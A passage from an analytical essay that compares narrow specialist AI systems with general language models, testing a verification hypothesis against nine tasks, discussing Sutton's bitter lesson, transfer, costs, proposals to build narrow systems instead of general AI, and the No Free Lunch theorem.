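People can make a task easier to check by preparing in advance. Wei's examples are writing an answer key for a maths contest and test cases for a programming problem. Sometimes a mathematical trick makes checking easier. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds published a way to check the product of two matrices by multiplying both sides of the equation by a random vector and comparing the results. For matrices with 1,000 rows, one such test takes about 3 million multiplications instead of a billion, and ten tests miss fewer than one error in a thousand. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) contrasts Sudoku with matrix multiplication, which it wrongly describes as having no shortcut for checking the result.

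If an answer key is enough to make a task checkable, then nearly every benchmark is checkable, including Jeopardy! clues and Winograd schemas, and the hypothesis can't separate narrow victories from general ones. It needs a stricter definition, under which a program can check answers to problems that nobody has answered yet. Chess games and Lean proofs meet this definition. Programming contests nearly do, but somebody has to write the tests. Commonsense tasks do not, and *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) classes commonsense as non-verifiable.

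The looser definition weakens Wei's own evidence. He notes that AI has solved most benchmarks so far and that most were easy to verify. But he also says that a hard-to-verify benchmark would struggle to become popular. That leaves very few hard-to-verify benchmarks for comparison, so the high success rate on easy-to-verify ones can't show that easy verification was the reason.

### Testing it on the cases

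The table uses the stricter definition of a check. It leaves out hybrids such as Cicero, where both halves did part of the task.

| Task | Simulator | Automatic check | Examples with answers | First to match people | Leads in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | exact | yes | 700,000 expert games | specialist, 1997 | specialists |
| Go | exact | yes | 30 million positions, later none | specialist, 2016 | specialists |
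| Quiz questions | none | no | over 14,000 old clues | specialist, 2011 | general models |
| Commonsense | none | no | 273 schemas, later about 41,000 similar questions | fine-tuned language model, 2019 (nearly) | general models |
| Translation | none | unreliable | millions of sentences | specialist, 2018 (single sentences of news) | general models and specialists made from them |
| Olympiad mathematics | Lean | yes, in Lean | few formal proofs | specialists, 2024 (silver); general models, 2025 (gold) | general models |
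| Programming contests | exact | yes, given tests | past problems with tests | specialist made from a general model, 2023 | general models, some with contest training |
| Driving | approximate | partial | millions of miles | specialist (crash rates on city streets) | specialists |
| Protein structure | too slow | no, needs experiments | about 170,000 structures | specialist, 2020 (matched experiments) | specialists |

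The hypothesis is that specialists lead wherever there is an exact simulator or an automatic check, and general models lead elsewhere. Going by the last column, it is right about chess, Go, quiz questions, commonsense and translation, but wrong about mathematics, programming, driving and proteins. That is five out of nine, about what one would expect from tossing a coin.

The column for which kind of system first matched people fits the pattern no better. Chess and Go fit, and so does commonsense, where hand-built programs failed and pretrained models succeeded. Mathematics fits if a silver medal counts as matching people. But narrow systems also came first on quiz questions, translation, driving and proteins, none of which has an exact simulator or a reliable automatic check.

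These four tasks did have a large store of examples. During training, a program can check its output against the stored answers, though only for the problems in the collection. Hassabis's criteria cover this case because they accept either data or a simulator. A better version of the first claim is that a specialist needs plenty of practice material for its own task, and it matters little whether a simulator or people supply it.

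Easy verification does make a difference on unusual problems. A simulator can produce new positions indefinitely, while a collection of examples prepares a system only for problems that resemble them. Watson did badly in oncology, where there were few patients to learn from. Specialized translation systems handled ordinary ambiguous words but failed on Winograd-style sentences.

### Checkable rewards work for general models too

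The hypothesis fails most clearly in mathematics and programming, probably because developers can use a check to train any kind of model. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a language model attempts a problem and receives a reward if its final answer matches the known one or its program passes the tests. Karpathy, in another passage from Willison (2025), described this as a major new stage of training for language models in 2025. This method gave general models much of the advantage that AlphaZero had.

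Pretraining probably gave general models a further advantage. A check is useful for training only if some attempts succeed. In Go, even two programs playing at random produce a winner. But a random string of Lean commands almost never proves an olympiad problem, so a program starting from random weights might train for years without earning a reward. Even AlphaProof began with some pretraining, and a broadly pretrained model starts with more of the knowledge it needs.

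By July 2026 the olympiad could no longer distinguish between the best systems. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports that the Chinese company RedNote announced the first perfect score by an AI model. InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026) adds that an American investor, Deedy Das, tried the same problems on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot and the mathematics startup Axiom Math. All four scored 42 out of 42, which only seven of the 666 human contestants achieved.

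OpenAI's 2025 gold medal is a different problem for the hypothesis, because the model wrote its proofs in ordinary language, which no program can check reliably. Alexander Wei, who led the work, said in his announcement that this required going beyond clear-cut verifiable rewards (reproduced in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*). His colleague Sheryl Hsu told Scientific American that the team had developed ways to grade outputs that aren't single answers (*Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?*, 2025).

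Proofs are only moderately hard to verify, though. Experts take a long time to read them but nearly always agree eventually, and the three former medallists who graded OpenAI's proofs were unanimous. Alexander Wei contrasted mathematics with poetry, where readers disagree much more. The result suggests that slow verification is no great obstacle, but it doesn't show that a model can learn as well where there is no agreed answer.

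Yin, Fu and colleagues (*Where and What to Reward?*, 2026) tested more directly how much an exact check matters. They trained copies of a small pretrained model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 5,000 prompts each. One copy was given competition maths problems and rewarded when its final answer was right. Another was given ordinary chat requests and rewarded using scores from a separate model, which had been trained on human preferences and was not shown correct answers.

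| Training | Maths (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Maths, with exact checks | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Chat, with a preference model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

The chat-trained copy improved at maths and programming almost as much as the one that trained on maths. The exact check still helped on the hardest problems, from a contest called AIME, where the maths-trained copy scored 14.3 and the chat-trained copy scored 11.7. Yin and colleagues suggest that the preference model had learned something about correctness. Most of the gain in maths came with only 1,000 prompts, so it also seems likely that pretraining had supplied much of the skill and that either kind of reward brought it out.

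The model was small and trained only briefly, so the results may not carry over to the leading models, which train on checkable problems for far longer. Bengio and colleagues report that experts disagree about whether gains from this kind of training spread beyond mathematics and programming. In this small model, maths training improved conversation a good deal, but less than half as much as chat training did.

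Developers are also building substitutes for exact checks. One is a rubric, a list of specific points that a second model scores separately. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* describes consistent gains from rubrics on medical and scientific questions over asking a model for one overall verdict. If such methods keep improving, fewer tasks will count as uncheckable.

### Closed and open tasks

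A rival explanation is that narrow systems win at closed tasks, where the rules determine everything that can happen, and general models win at open ones. Sutton distinguished closed from open tasks in this way in 2001. A programmer can write down what every chess move does, but nobody can say for certain whether someone will be in her office when you arrive.

The rival explanation, that narrow systems win in closed domains, is hard to separate from the verification hypothesis, because anyone who can write an exact simulator must already know everything that can happen. Chess and Go are therefore both closed and easy to check. Proteins help distinguish the two explanations. They are closed in the sense that every input is a string of the same 20 amino acids, but there is no easy way to check an answer. A specialist system leads there, as the closed-domain explanation predicts.

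They also differ on open tasks whose answers are easy to check. Wei mentions BrowseComp, a set of questions that may require browsing hundreds of websites but whose answers are quick to confirm. The verification hypothesis implies that a specialist system without broad pretraining could learn to answer them, which seems doubtful because the system would have to understand whatever the websites contained.

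Openness doesn't account for the whole table either. Quiz clues, news articles and city streets are all open, and specialist systems matched people at each of them. Formal mathematics is closed, yet general models overtook the specialist systems. Openness better explains which parts of a task a specialist system gets wrong, such as handling an unusual road closure, than which kind of system wins.

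### The confound of date

There were no broad general models before about 2019, so any earlier victory had to go to a narrow system. Narrow systems matched people at four of the nine tasks before then: chess, quiz questions, Go and single sentences of news translation. Only chess and Go had exact simulators, so the verification hypothesis predicts two of these results, while the date predicts all four.

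The early victories can't show that these tasks favoured narrow systems, because there were no general models to compare the winners with. If GPT-3 had existed in 2011, IBM might never have built Watson.

The date can't explain everything, since specialists still lead at four tasks years after general models appeared. They may lead partly because they had a head start. Chess engines have had decades of work, and anyone who wants a strong move can run one on a phone, so developers have little reason to put much effort into teaching a language model to play as well. Noam Brown, who spent years on AI for poker and Diplomacy, said on Sequoia Capital's podcast that by 2025 progress was so fast that building a system for a single task no longer seemed a good use of time. He added that narrow AI can still far surpass general AI in some domains.

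A simpler rule fits every entry in the table's last column: general models lead where the output is ordinary text or code, and specialists lead where it is a board move, a path for a car or a set of coordinates. The rule was chosen after seeing only nine results, which is a reason to distrust it, and chess moves are easy to write as text, which weakens the distinction. But it would make sense if general models did best at tasks similar to their pretraining data, whether or not a program can check the answers.

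### Which observations would tell them apart

A fairly clean experiment would be to train a general model at chess by self-play, with as much computing power as a leading engine received, while preserving its other abilities. If it caught up, the engines' present lead would reflect what developers have chosen to work on. If it stayed far behind, something about chess would favour specialists, perhaps that a small network can evaluate many thousands of positions a second. QUEEN can't settle this because its skill came from a chess engine.

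The opposite experiment is to remove pretraining in mathematics. A team could train a Lean prover from random weights with 2026 computing power and an unlimited supply of machine-made problems, starting with very easy ones. If the verification hypothesis is right, the prover would eventually match the best human contestants. If the prover stalled while an equally large pretrained model kept improving, perfect verification alone would not be enough.

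Ordinary jobs could supply many more cases than nine. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) scores 17,893 work tasks by how feasible it would be to train AI on them with reinforcement learning, taking into account how hard the results are to verify. Of 894 occupations, 47 score zero. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) measures progress using workers' evaluations of AI output, and finds that success rates have risen at a similar pace on short and long tasks. These evaluations don't require automatic checks, so they avoid the bias in Wei's benchmarks. Success rates should rise faster on tasks with high feasibility scores if checks drive progress, or on the tasks that people have written most about if broad pretraining matters more.

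## The bitter lesson: general methods or general models

People who expect general models to win often cite Richard Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson", in which he argues that general methods beat methods built on human knowledge of a task. But he was writing about methods, not models, and the research in his main examples led to systems that each did one kind of task. His lesson favors general models only if training on many tasks helps with each of them and one large training run is cheaper than many small ones. The evidence for both premises is mixed.

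### What Sutton claimed

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concluded from 70 years of AI research that the most effective methods are general ones that make use of computing power, chiefly search and learning. Researchers keep building their knowledge of a task into their systems. This helps at first, but progress then levels off, and others overtake them by running search or learning on faster machines.

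Sutton's main reason for favoring general methods is that computing power keeps getting cheaper. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 podcast episode, he assumed that it doubles every 18 months, or grows about tenfold in five years. If a researcher writes rules about good chess play that help a program as much as a tenfold increase in computing power, a rival who writes no such rules can match that program in five years by buying a new computer.

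But the researcher can buy the new computer too, and if the rules still help on it, the rival never catches up. Sutton's argument therefore also requires that the rules hinder progress. He argued that they usually do, because writing rules takes time away from improving search or learning, researchers grow attached to their approach, and built-in knowledge complicates a program so that it gains less from extra computing power. He admitted that none of this has to happen. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Richard Sutton* (2025) that the lesson was an observation about one period of history and might not apply to the next 70 years.

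### The four examples

Two of Sutton's examples are chess and Go. Deep Blue fits the lesson only partly, since it relied on handwritten chess knowledge as well as massive search. AlphaGo Zero fits better, because it learned without human games and beat the version of AlphaGo that had learned from them.

The third example is speech recognition. In the 1970s the American defence research agency DARPA sponsored a competition in which some teams built knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract into their programs. Others used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a series of hidden states, such as parts of words, that each produce certain sounds with certain probabilities. The program looks for the series of states most likely to have produced a recording. According to Sutton, the statistical methods won, and deep learning later did much better with less human knowledge,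 more computation and huge training sets.

In computer vision, early programs searched images for edges or simple solid shapes. Later ones used SIFT, a hand-designed way of describing distinctive points in a picture so that a program can find them again at another size or angle. Modern neural networks learn such features themselves. The networks Sutton described still had human knowledge built in, but only as a few broad assumptions. For example, they used convolution, which applies the same small detector all over the image and so assumes that a cat's ear looks much the same in a corner as in the middle.

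A speech recogniser of this kind turns recordings into words and can't play chess. The essay therefore gives no direct support to general models. Patel made a similar point to Sutton, crediting Toby Ord. He said MuZero was a general framework for training specialists and had to be trained separately for each game. Sutton replied that DeepMind hadn't been trying to build one agent for every game, and that a general agent would treat chess and Atari as different situations in the same world. He may be right about what the method allows, but his reply doesn't show that learning Atari would make an agent better at chess.

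Sutton doesn't expect one model to do everything. On the Sequoia Capital podcast, the hosts asked whether success would mean a single mind with a single set of weights. He answered that there would be "a single design" but many minds. Khurram Javed, who founded a company with him, said the world contains far too much for one system to learn, so different copies would learn different things. These minds would share a method but not a set of weights, and each would be much broader than a Go program.

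### Does learning many tasks help with each one?

Positive transfer occurs when training on one task improves performance on another. Yin and colleagues found some in their small model, where training on mathematics also made it better at conversation.

*Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) reports a much larger effect in biology. It compares a very large general model with a specialised one, Biology-Instruction, trained on the same underlying biological data. The general model scored 78.14 on a protein fluorescence task and 72.70 on an enzyme function task, while the specialist scored 2.57 and 19.79. But the general model was also larger, and its developers had rewritten the data in more fluent prose, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of breadth from the benefits of size and better text. The score of 2.57 also suggests that the specialist had hardly learned the fluorescence task.

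Another kind of evidence comes from routers, programs that send each question to one of several language models. If models had very different specialities, a router would need to know what each was good at. *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (2026) tests a simpler description, in which each model has one ability θ, each question has one difficulty d, and

probability of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − d))

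This has the same form as the Elo formula, with questions as the opponents. A model of ability 2 has a 73% chance on a question of difficulty 1, and a model of ability 0 has a 27% chance. The formula fitted the results well. Among a mixture of cheap and expensive models, overall ability mattered much more than speciality, although speciality can still matter when choosing among the leading models. So a language model that is better at one thing tends to be better at most others. Positive transfer would produce this pattern, but so would developers training harder on every subject. The test also compared language models only with one another, not with systems like Stockfish or AlphaFold.

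In theory, a model can be general without losing accuracy. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) proves that a general model with zero avoidable prediction error, averaged across tasks, matches every specialist on the specialist's own task. Avoidable error can't be negative on any task, so if the average is zero, it must be zero on each.

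Real models don't reach zero avoidable error, and their average error can be small even when their error on a rare task is large. If chess makes up one ten-thousandth of the training text, an avoidable error of 2 units on chess adds only 0.0002 to the average, so removing it barely improves the model's overall result. This may be partly why general models are poor at chess.

Training on one task can also make a model worse at another, an effect called negative transfer. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) gives two ways this can happen, citing a 2017 survey by Sebastian Ruder. Tasks may compete for a model's limited capacity or pull its weights in opposite directions. For example, if one task calls for raising a weight by 3 and another for lowering it by 2, training on both raises it by 1. The first task improves more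 slowly, and the second gets worse. Rei and colleagues had to guard against a related problem, the loss of conversational ability, when they trained their translation models.

Sutton is more pessimistic about transfer than most people who cite him. "We're not seeing transfer anywhere," he told Patel. He thinks the usual training procedure finds a solution to the problems it is given, but nothing in it favours a solution that also works on new ones. When models do generalise well, he credits researchers who tried different designs until one worked. His remark is too strong as a description of results, since GPT-3 did many tasks that nobody had trained it for separately. He has a better case that no known method reliably produces transfer, so anyone who expects a general model to overtake a particular narrow system has to hope that transfer occurs on that system's task.

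### Is one large training run cheaper than many?

A company can train a general model once and use it for thousands of jobs, whereas each specialist model needs its own training. But a small specialist is often cheaper to run, so which costs less overall depends on how much work each job involves.

The vision models in *Multimodality as Supervision* (2026) learn only from data collected in the place where they will work. Some outperformed general models that were pretrained on internet images and cost four times as much to run. But each new place requires another round of pretraining. Suppose that costs $300 for one building, and that processing a million images costs $4 with the general model and $1 with the specialist. The specialist becomes cheaper overall after 100 million images. The owner of a thousand buildings with few images from each would spend less with the general model.

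Combining general and specialist models can work better than using either alone. *The Complexity Router* (2026) covers forecasting for 5,089 data series, where the general model is one pretrained on many kinds of series. Sending the 30% of series that suited it best to that model, and the rest to small specialist models, cut the cost of running the system by 70% and slightly reduced the error, from 0.989 to 0.970. The study also found that newer general models were catching up with specialists on exchange rates.

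Small specialist models do less well at open-ended language. In *Model of Models* (2026), a network generates a small specialist for each new task. These specialists matched or beat other ways of adapting a model on narrow families of tasks, while using far fewer resources. But they did badly at predicting text, and the shortfall grew as the models got larger. The largest language models in the study had only 15 million parameters, so it is weak evidence about leading systems, but the pattern resembles the one in question answering and translation.

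*When Smaller Models Win* (Rosenblat, 2026, republished by O'Reilly) lists small models that have beaten much larger ones. A 4-billion-parameter model beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 on some information-search tests, and another of the same size beat the GPT-5 models in a few kinds of negotiation, such as salary bargaining. Those general models are now old. Rosenblat also acknowledges that a general model makes more sense while a company is still working out what it needs.

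Many small specialists also begin as general models. Rosenblat recommends LoRA, which leaves a pretrained model's weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. For a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a typical LoRA trains two added grids of 4,096 by 8, or about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Specialists made this way are cheap because somebody has already paid for the general pretraining. This is evidence that one large pretraining run can be good value, but not that people should use the resulting general model for every job.

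*An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) makes a broader case against paying for unneeded generality, which costs energy, memory and time. It proposes choosing the model with the highest value of

performance in the domain / (energy + λ × cost)

where λ sets how much money counts relative to energy. The formula needs a minimum standard to go with it. If one model scores 60 and has a combined cost of 1, and another scores 95 at a combined cost of 2, the formula prefers the first by 60 to 47.5, even if the task is reading X-rays.

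### Are language models an example of the lesson?

Most developers of language models assume that their models follow the bitter lesson. *Animals vs Ghosts* (Karpathy, 2025) explains that the models improve steadily as developers add computing power, and that researchers now judge new ideas by whether they are "bitter lesson pilled", meaning that they benefit automatically from more computation. Karpathy found it amusing that Sutton himself wasn't convinced that language models follow the lesson.

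Sutton told Patel that language models clearly use massive computation but also build in a lot of human knowledge, since people wrote the text. He expects that developers will run out of text and that systems that learn from their own experience will overtake language models, as happened to handwritten chess rules. In 2026 he called language models both a positive and a negative example of the lesson.

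He also objects to what the models learn from. A chess program learns from whether its moves won the game, but a model that predicts text learns only what a person would say next, and the text doesn't show whether that was the right thing to say. The model's weights also stop changing once it is in use, so it doesn't learn from its mistakes.

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Sutton write in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that programs trained in simulators could discover things for themselves but had narrow successes, while models trained on human text gained breadth but lost that ability. As an alternative, they propose agents with both, which would act for months or years and receive rewards based on measured results. If a user asked to get fitter, for example, a neural network might compute a reward from heart rate, sleep and steps, and the user could correct it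 if the advice wasn't helping. They say this change has already begun with AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 human proofs and then generated 100 million more. Sutton and the developers of language models both want broad systems but disagree about how to get them.

Patel (2025) replied in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* that learning from text and learning from experience work well together. Reinforcement learning gives a model very little information. A verdict of right or wrong carries at most one bit, even though the attempt may run to tens of thousands of words, and if the model succeeds only 1% of the time, the average falls to about 0.08 bits. Text supplies a correction at every word, so a model can learn enough from it to start succeeding at hard problems, and then improve through practice. AlphaGo, for example, started from human games and still became superhuman.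 Patel borrowed the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever's comparison of human text to fossil fuel, which will run out but was needed to get from water wheels to solar panels.

Sutton had already answered this in the interview. He said that starting with human knowledge did not have to be bad in principle, but in practice it always had been, because people got locked into it.

Karpathy doubts that Go can teach us much, because it is such a simple and closed world. He also doesn't think animals learn from scratch. A newborn zebra can run within an hour, and it could not learn that by twitching its muscles at random, so evolution must have supplied most of the skill. He calls pretraining "our crappy evolution", a practical substitute for evolution, which nobody can feasibly repeat. He concludes that language models follow the bitter lesson in practice but fall short of its ideal, since people still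 write the text, choose the examples and design the practice problems.

Some later evidence suggests that language models follow the pattern Sutton described, needing less of this human contribution as they grow. *Ring-Zero* (2026) describes using only reinforcement learning to train language models to reason. A model with 104 billion parameters needed a hand-designed reward to make it organise its answers and check its own work, while a model with a trillion parameters learned to do both without that reward.

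So far, starting from human text hasn't been the handicap that Sutton expected. Silver and Sutton wrote in April 2025 that new theorems lie beyond existing human data, and they credited AlphaProof's success to learning from its own experience. Three months later, language models trained first on human text and then by reinforcement learning scored higher than AlphaProof had in 2024, and in 2026 Claude Fable 5 disproved the Jacobian conjecture. These results support Patel's case for starting from human text. They also fit Sutton's view that experience has to take over from imitation, and they don't rule out that a system trained without human text will eventually surpass language models, as AlphaGo Zero surpassed AlphaGo.

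### Domain knowledge and domain focus

Whether people write in a system's knowledge is separate from how many tasks the system does, and all four combinations exist. Cyc, in the table, is a database of everyday facts that Douglas Lenat's team began writing by hand in 1984.

| | People wrote in much of the knowledge | The system learned nearly all of it |
|---|---|---|
| One task | Deep Blue | AlphaZero's chess network |
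| Many tasks | Cyc | GPT-3 |

Sutton's lesson predicts that systems in the right-hand column will beat those in the left, but not whether the top or bottom row will win. SimpleFold, for instance, follows the lesson by dropping most protein-specific design, but it is still a specialist. Goldfeder and colleagues accept the lesson and still favour specialists, because they expect that builders will need to know less and less about proteins but that a system may still gain from working only on proteins.

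Specialising saves computing power, but the bitter lesson may not extend to it, because a specialist's advantage can last even as computing power gets cheaper. Suppose a general model spends 1% of its training on a task and gains nothing from the other 99%. It needs 100 times the specialist's computing power to get the same amount of practice. At Sutton's rate of growth, that becomes affordable in about ten years, but the specialist's developers can use the cheaper computing power too, so they stay ahead for as long as more practice keeps improving the result.

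Specialised systems lose their lead only if general models make up the difference with what they learn from other tasks, or if the task has a ceiling that both can reach. Olympiad mathematics has such a ceiling, and now that several models have got full marks, the contest is no longer a useful test of whether specialising helps. Even when both reach the ceiling, the specialised system can still cost less.

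## What the record says about building narrow systems instead of general AI

The proposal to build narrow superhuman systems and leave general AI unbuilt needs more support than the victories at chess and Go. The full argument has four premises:

1. Narrow systems have done tasks that people said would need general intelligence.
2. The benefits people want from AI come from similar tasks.
3. Developers can build the necessary narrow systems without first building a general model.
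4. Developers and buyers would choose those systems over general models.

If all four are true, people could do without general AI and lose little. The argument is weakest on whether anyone would choose to build narrow systems, and on whether those systems can do without general models.

### The proposals

The engineer Eric Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, described general intelligence as a collection of services instead of a single mind. One system translates, another designs machine parts, and others develop new services as people ask for them. Together they could do whatever a general AI could, although no single system would need broad goals. Drexler concluded that general agents "offer no compelling value" beyond this. He still thought a translation system could safely have broad knowledge of the world, as long as its task was only to translate.

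The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, wants governments to stop companies from building AI that combines high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. He would allow "Tool AI", which lacks at least one of the three. AlphaGo qualifies because it was very capable but narrow and easy to control. A general system of roughly human ability that people supervise would also qualify. He thinks any system with two of the three properties still needs careful management.

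In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Mustafa Suleyman (2025) announced a Microsoft team that would build superintelligence for particular domains, such as medicine. He expects such systems to be easier to contain than an unlimited one. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft meant the plan as a contrast with the goals of OpenAI and Meta.

Goldfeder and colleagues favour specialised systems because they expect better performance, not greater safety. They propose "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", a system that could learn to outperform people at any task they do, and to do useful tasks they can't. It would first learn generic knowledge from unlabelled data and then specialise. The proposal fits poorly with the argument that narrow systems are safer, because a system that met this definition could also learn to persuade people or write its own software.

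None of these proposals would limit every model to one task. Drexler would limit the job a system is given, Aguirre would limit a combination of properties, and Goldfeder and colleagues propose no limits.

### Narrow systems have done tasks said to need general intelligence

Deep Blue and AlphaGo are enough to show that narrow systems beat some tasks once thought to need general intelligence, and Watson and Waymo's cars add partial support. But narrow systems did not do every task on the list. They struggled with commonsense puzzles and with translations that required commonsense knowledge.

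A supporter of narrow systems can accept all this, because the proposal requires them only for the tasks that produce most of the benefit, not for every task. But then the record of past successes matters less than what people want from AI.

### The benefits people want come from similar tasks

Aguirre argues that science needs better tools more than it needs artificial scientists. He points out that the world already has nuclear physicists, and that they would benefit enormously from programs that predict and model things for them. AlphaFold is the best example of such a tool, since biologists could use its results in all kinds of research.

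Suleyman's three examples fit the premise less well. They are cheap clean energy, medical diagnosis and a personal companion for everyone. Parts of the energy problem, such as finding better battery materials, do resemble protein folding. But the companion's task is about as open-ended as a task can be, because it would help people study, organise their lives and feel supported, and would sometimes have to disagree with them.

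Suleyman's medical example is Microsoft's MAI-DxO, which solved 85% of a set of difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while doctors working without colleagues or reference books solved about 20%. He calls MAI-DxO an "orchestrator" because it coordinates other models. Microsoft got its best result by using it with OpenAI's o3, a general model that solved about 79% of the cases on its own, so MAI-DxO is narrow only in its purpose.

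Aguirre would reply to examples like the companion that his proposal allows moderately capable general systems. He relies on people to do whatever the tools can't. Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop and specialist programs eliminate two years of laboratory work. People still have to spend eight years choosing the target, running trials and interpreting the results. A general AI might take over much of that work, but it couldn't shorten the time needed to see whether patients stay well.

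Aguirre accepts that cures would arrive later and calls this "a real cost". He still thinks waiting is the better bet, because people can build general AI later if they learn to make it safe, but may not be able to undo a disaster. His argument is strong if the chance of disaster is substantial, but weaker for anyone who thinks the chance is tiny, because people who die before the cures arrive will not benefit from them.

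### Developers can build specialists without a general model

AlphaZero and AlphaFold 2 show that narrow systems can be built without starting from a general model. According to Aguirre, AlphaFold took about 1/100,000 as much computation as GPT-4. A country that banned large general models could still have built either system.

Many newer narrow systems depend on general models. The best small translation systems began as general models, Nvidia's specialized programming system learned from one, and general models produced practice material for AlphaProof and Waymo's driving system.

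Aguirre notices the same trend. Companies already "distil" large models into smaller, more specialised ones by training the small model on the large one's output. He expects developers to spend perhaps half of a computing budget on general pretraining and the other half on a narrower set of tasks. The resulting model would be superhuman at those tasks and close to human level at everything else. He thinks that even driving, which looks like a narrow task, requires extensive knowledge of the world to be done reliably enough.

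General models can also write specialist programs, as they do in StarSkirmish, McPheeters's StarCraft test. Each model starts with a program, or "bot", that can only collect minerals, along with the source code of three demonstration bots and two standard code libraries. The model has an hour to play practice games, read reports on them and rewrite its code. The bot then plays without further help from the model, so the finished product is a narrow system, like Deep Blue.

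Each model produces five bots this way, and each bot plays 18 games against every opponent. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon won between 37% and 39% of their games against the full set of opponents, which includes some weak ones. But GPT-6 Astra won only 7% of its games against the three best bots written by people, or about 19 of 270.

An hour is very little time compared with the years people have spent on the strongest bots, so the result doesn't show that models can't write a good one. McPheeters found that the models that practised most against strong opponents usually scored highest, which suggests that more time would help. But the contest used only three two-player maps, and he says that real bot tournaments are much harder.

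For now, people who want the best StarCraft specialist would still do better to write it themselves. If general models catch up, specialists will become very cheap to build, but only for people who have a general model to write them. Drexler's proposal allows for this, because developing new services is one of the services he proposes. A company could keep the general model under close supervision and release only the specialists it writes. A policy against building any general models would rule this method out.

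A good reply to the whole objection about dependence is that specialist systems may need the general models that already exist without needing more powerful ones. Aguirre quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thought that models of GPT-4's size, with further refinement, could support 20 or 30 years of remarkable growth. Governments could in principle cap general models at some level and let developers keep turning them into specialist systems. But this policy differs from building narrow systems instead of general AI, because it accepts general models and limits how capable they become. By late 2026, existing general models could already do much more than GPT-4.

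### Does No Free Lunch favour specialists?

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that specialized systems will generally outperform general ones, which would give developers and buyers a good reason to choose them. Their argument rests partly on the fact that training a model on one task can make it worse at another. They also cite the No Free Lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s and which show that no learning algorithm does better than any other on average across all possible problems.

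Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, give an exact version for sorting things into k categories. If every possible way of assigning the categories is equally likely, then every algorithm's average error on cases it hasn't seen is

(k − 1) / k

With two categories, it is wrong half the time, no better than a coin toss.

One of their examples, about the colour of the sky, shows why. Suppose the sky can only be blue or green, and a program has seen three blue days. Of the 16 possible four-day sequences, two begin with three blue days, and one of those ends with a blue day and the other with a green one. If all 16 are equally likely, the three blue days are no evidence about the fourth.

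Nobody believes that about the sky, because we expect the world to have simple patterns. Lattimore and Hutter make this expectation precise by giving more weight to sequences that a short computer program can produce. The length of the shortest such program is a sequence's Kolmogorov complexity. As a simplified illustration, give each sequence a weight of 2^(−length), and suppose that "always blue" takes 3 bits to describe while "blue for three days, then green" takes 6. The weights are 1/8 and 1/64, so the chance of another blue day is

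(1/8) / (1/8 + 1/64) = 8/9

With this kind of weighting, the theorem no longer applies, and a single algorithm can beat guessing across all kinds of problems. Lattimore and Hutter call their first proof of this "extremely weak" because it doesn't establish how large the advantage is. They get much better results with a second algorithm, but no computer could run it exactly.

In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) looked for the same preference for simplicity in real data and real neural networks. They rearranged rows from tables of data, such as airline delays, into images and fed them to networks designed for computer vision. The networks learned to make useful predictions even though the data had no spatial structure to exploit. GPT-3 also strongly preferred sequences generated by simple rules, and even language models with random weights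 showed some of this preference.

Goldblum and colleagues also argue that a single system can choose a suitable method for each problem by testing several on spare data. If it tests m methods on n examples, then with 95% probability none of their measured error rates is too low by more than

√( (ln m + ln 20) / 2n )

With 10,000 examples, this is about 1.2 percentage points for one method and 2.2 for a thousand. So trying a thousand methods adds little risk of picking a bad one by luck, and nobody has to decide in advance which method suits which problem.

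These results remove the No Free Lunch theorem as an argument for narrow systems, but they don't show that general models are better. A vision network that learns something about airline delays may still do worse than a program designed to predict them. The theorem also fits this dispute poorly, because it concerns the assumptions built into a learning algorithm, not how many tasks a trained model can do. AlphaZero, for instance, used one algorithm to train a separate specialized network for each game.

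Goldfeder and colleagues also make a simpler argument, without the theorem, that a developer who spreads a fixed amount of energy over infinitely many tasks gives each one almost none. This is true, but developers of general models choose a finite set of related tasks, and what the model learns from one can help with another. Goldfeder and colleagues also allow an important exception. A system that folds both proteins and laundry might match a protein specialist if it "internally recovers specialization", for example by sending each input to a different part of its network. Many large language models work this way, and they are still general models for the people who use them and for anyone worried about what they could do.

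### Are people general?

The same theorem came up in a public argument in December 2025. Yann LeCun, one of Goldfeder's co-authors, said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence, because human intelligence is highly specialised. One of his examples was chess, which people play very badly compared with machines. In reply, Demis Hassabis accused LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*.

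A universal intelligence would do well in every environment a computer could simulate. Hassabis used "general" to mean something weaker, a system that could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He thinks brains and large AI models both come close to this. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, as the No Free Lunch theorem implies. But he found it remarkable that people could invent chess, science and passenger jets with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

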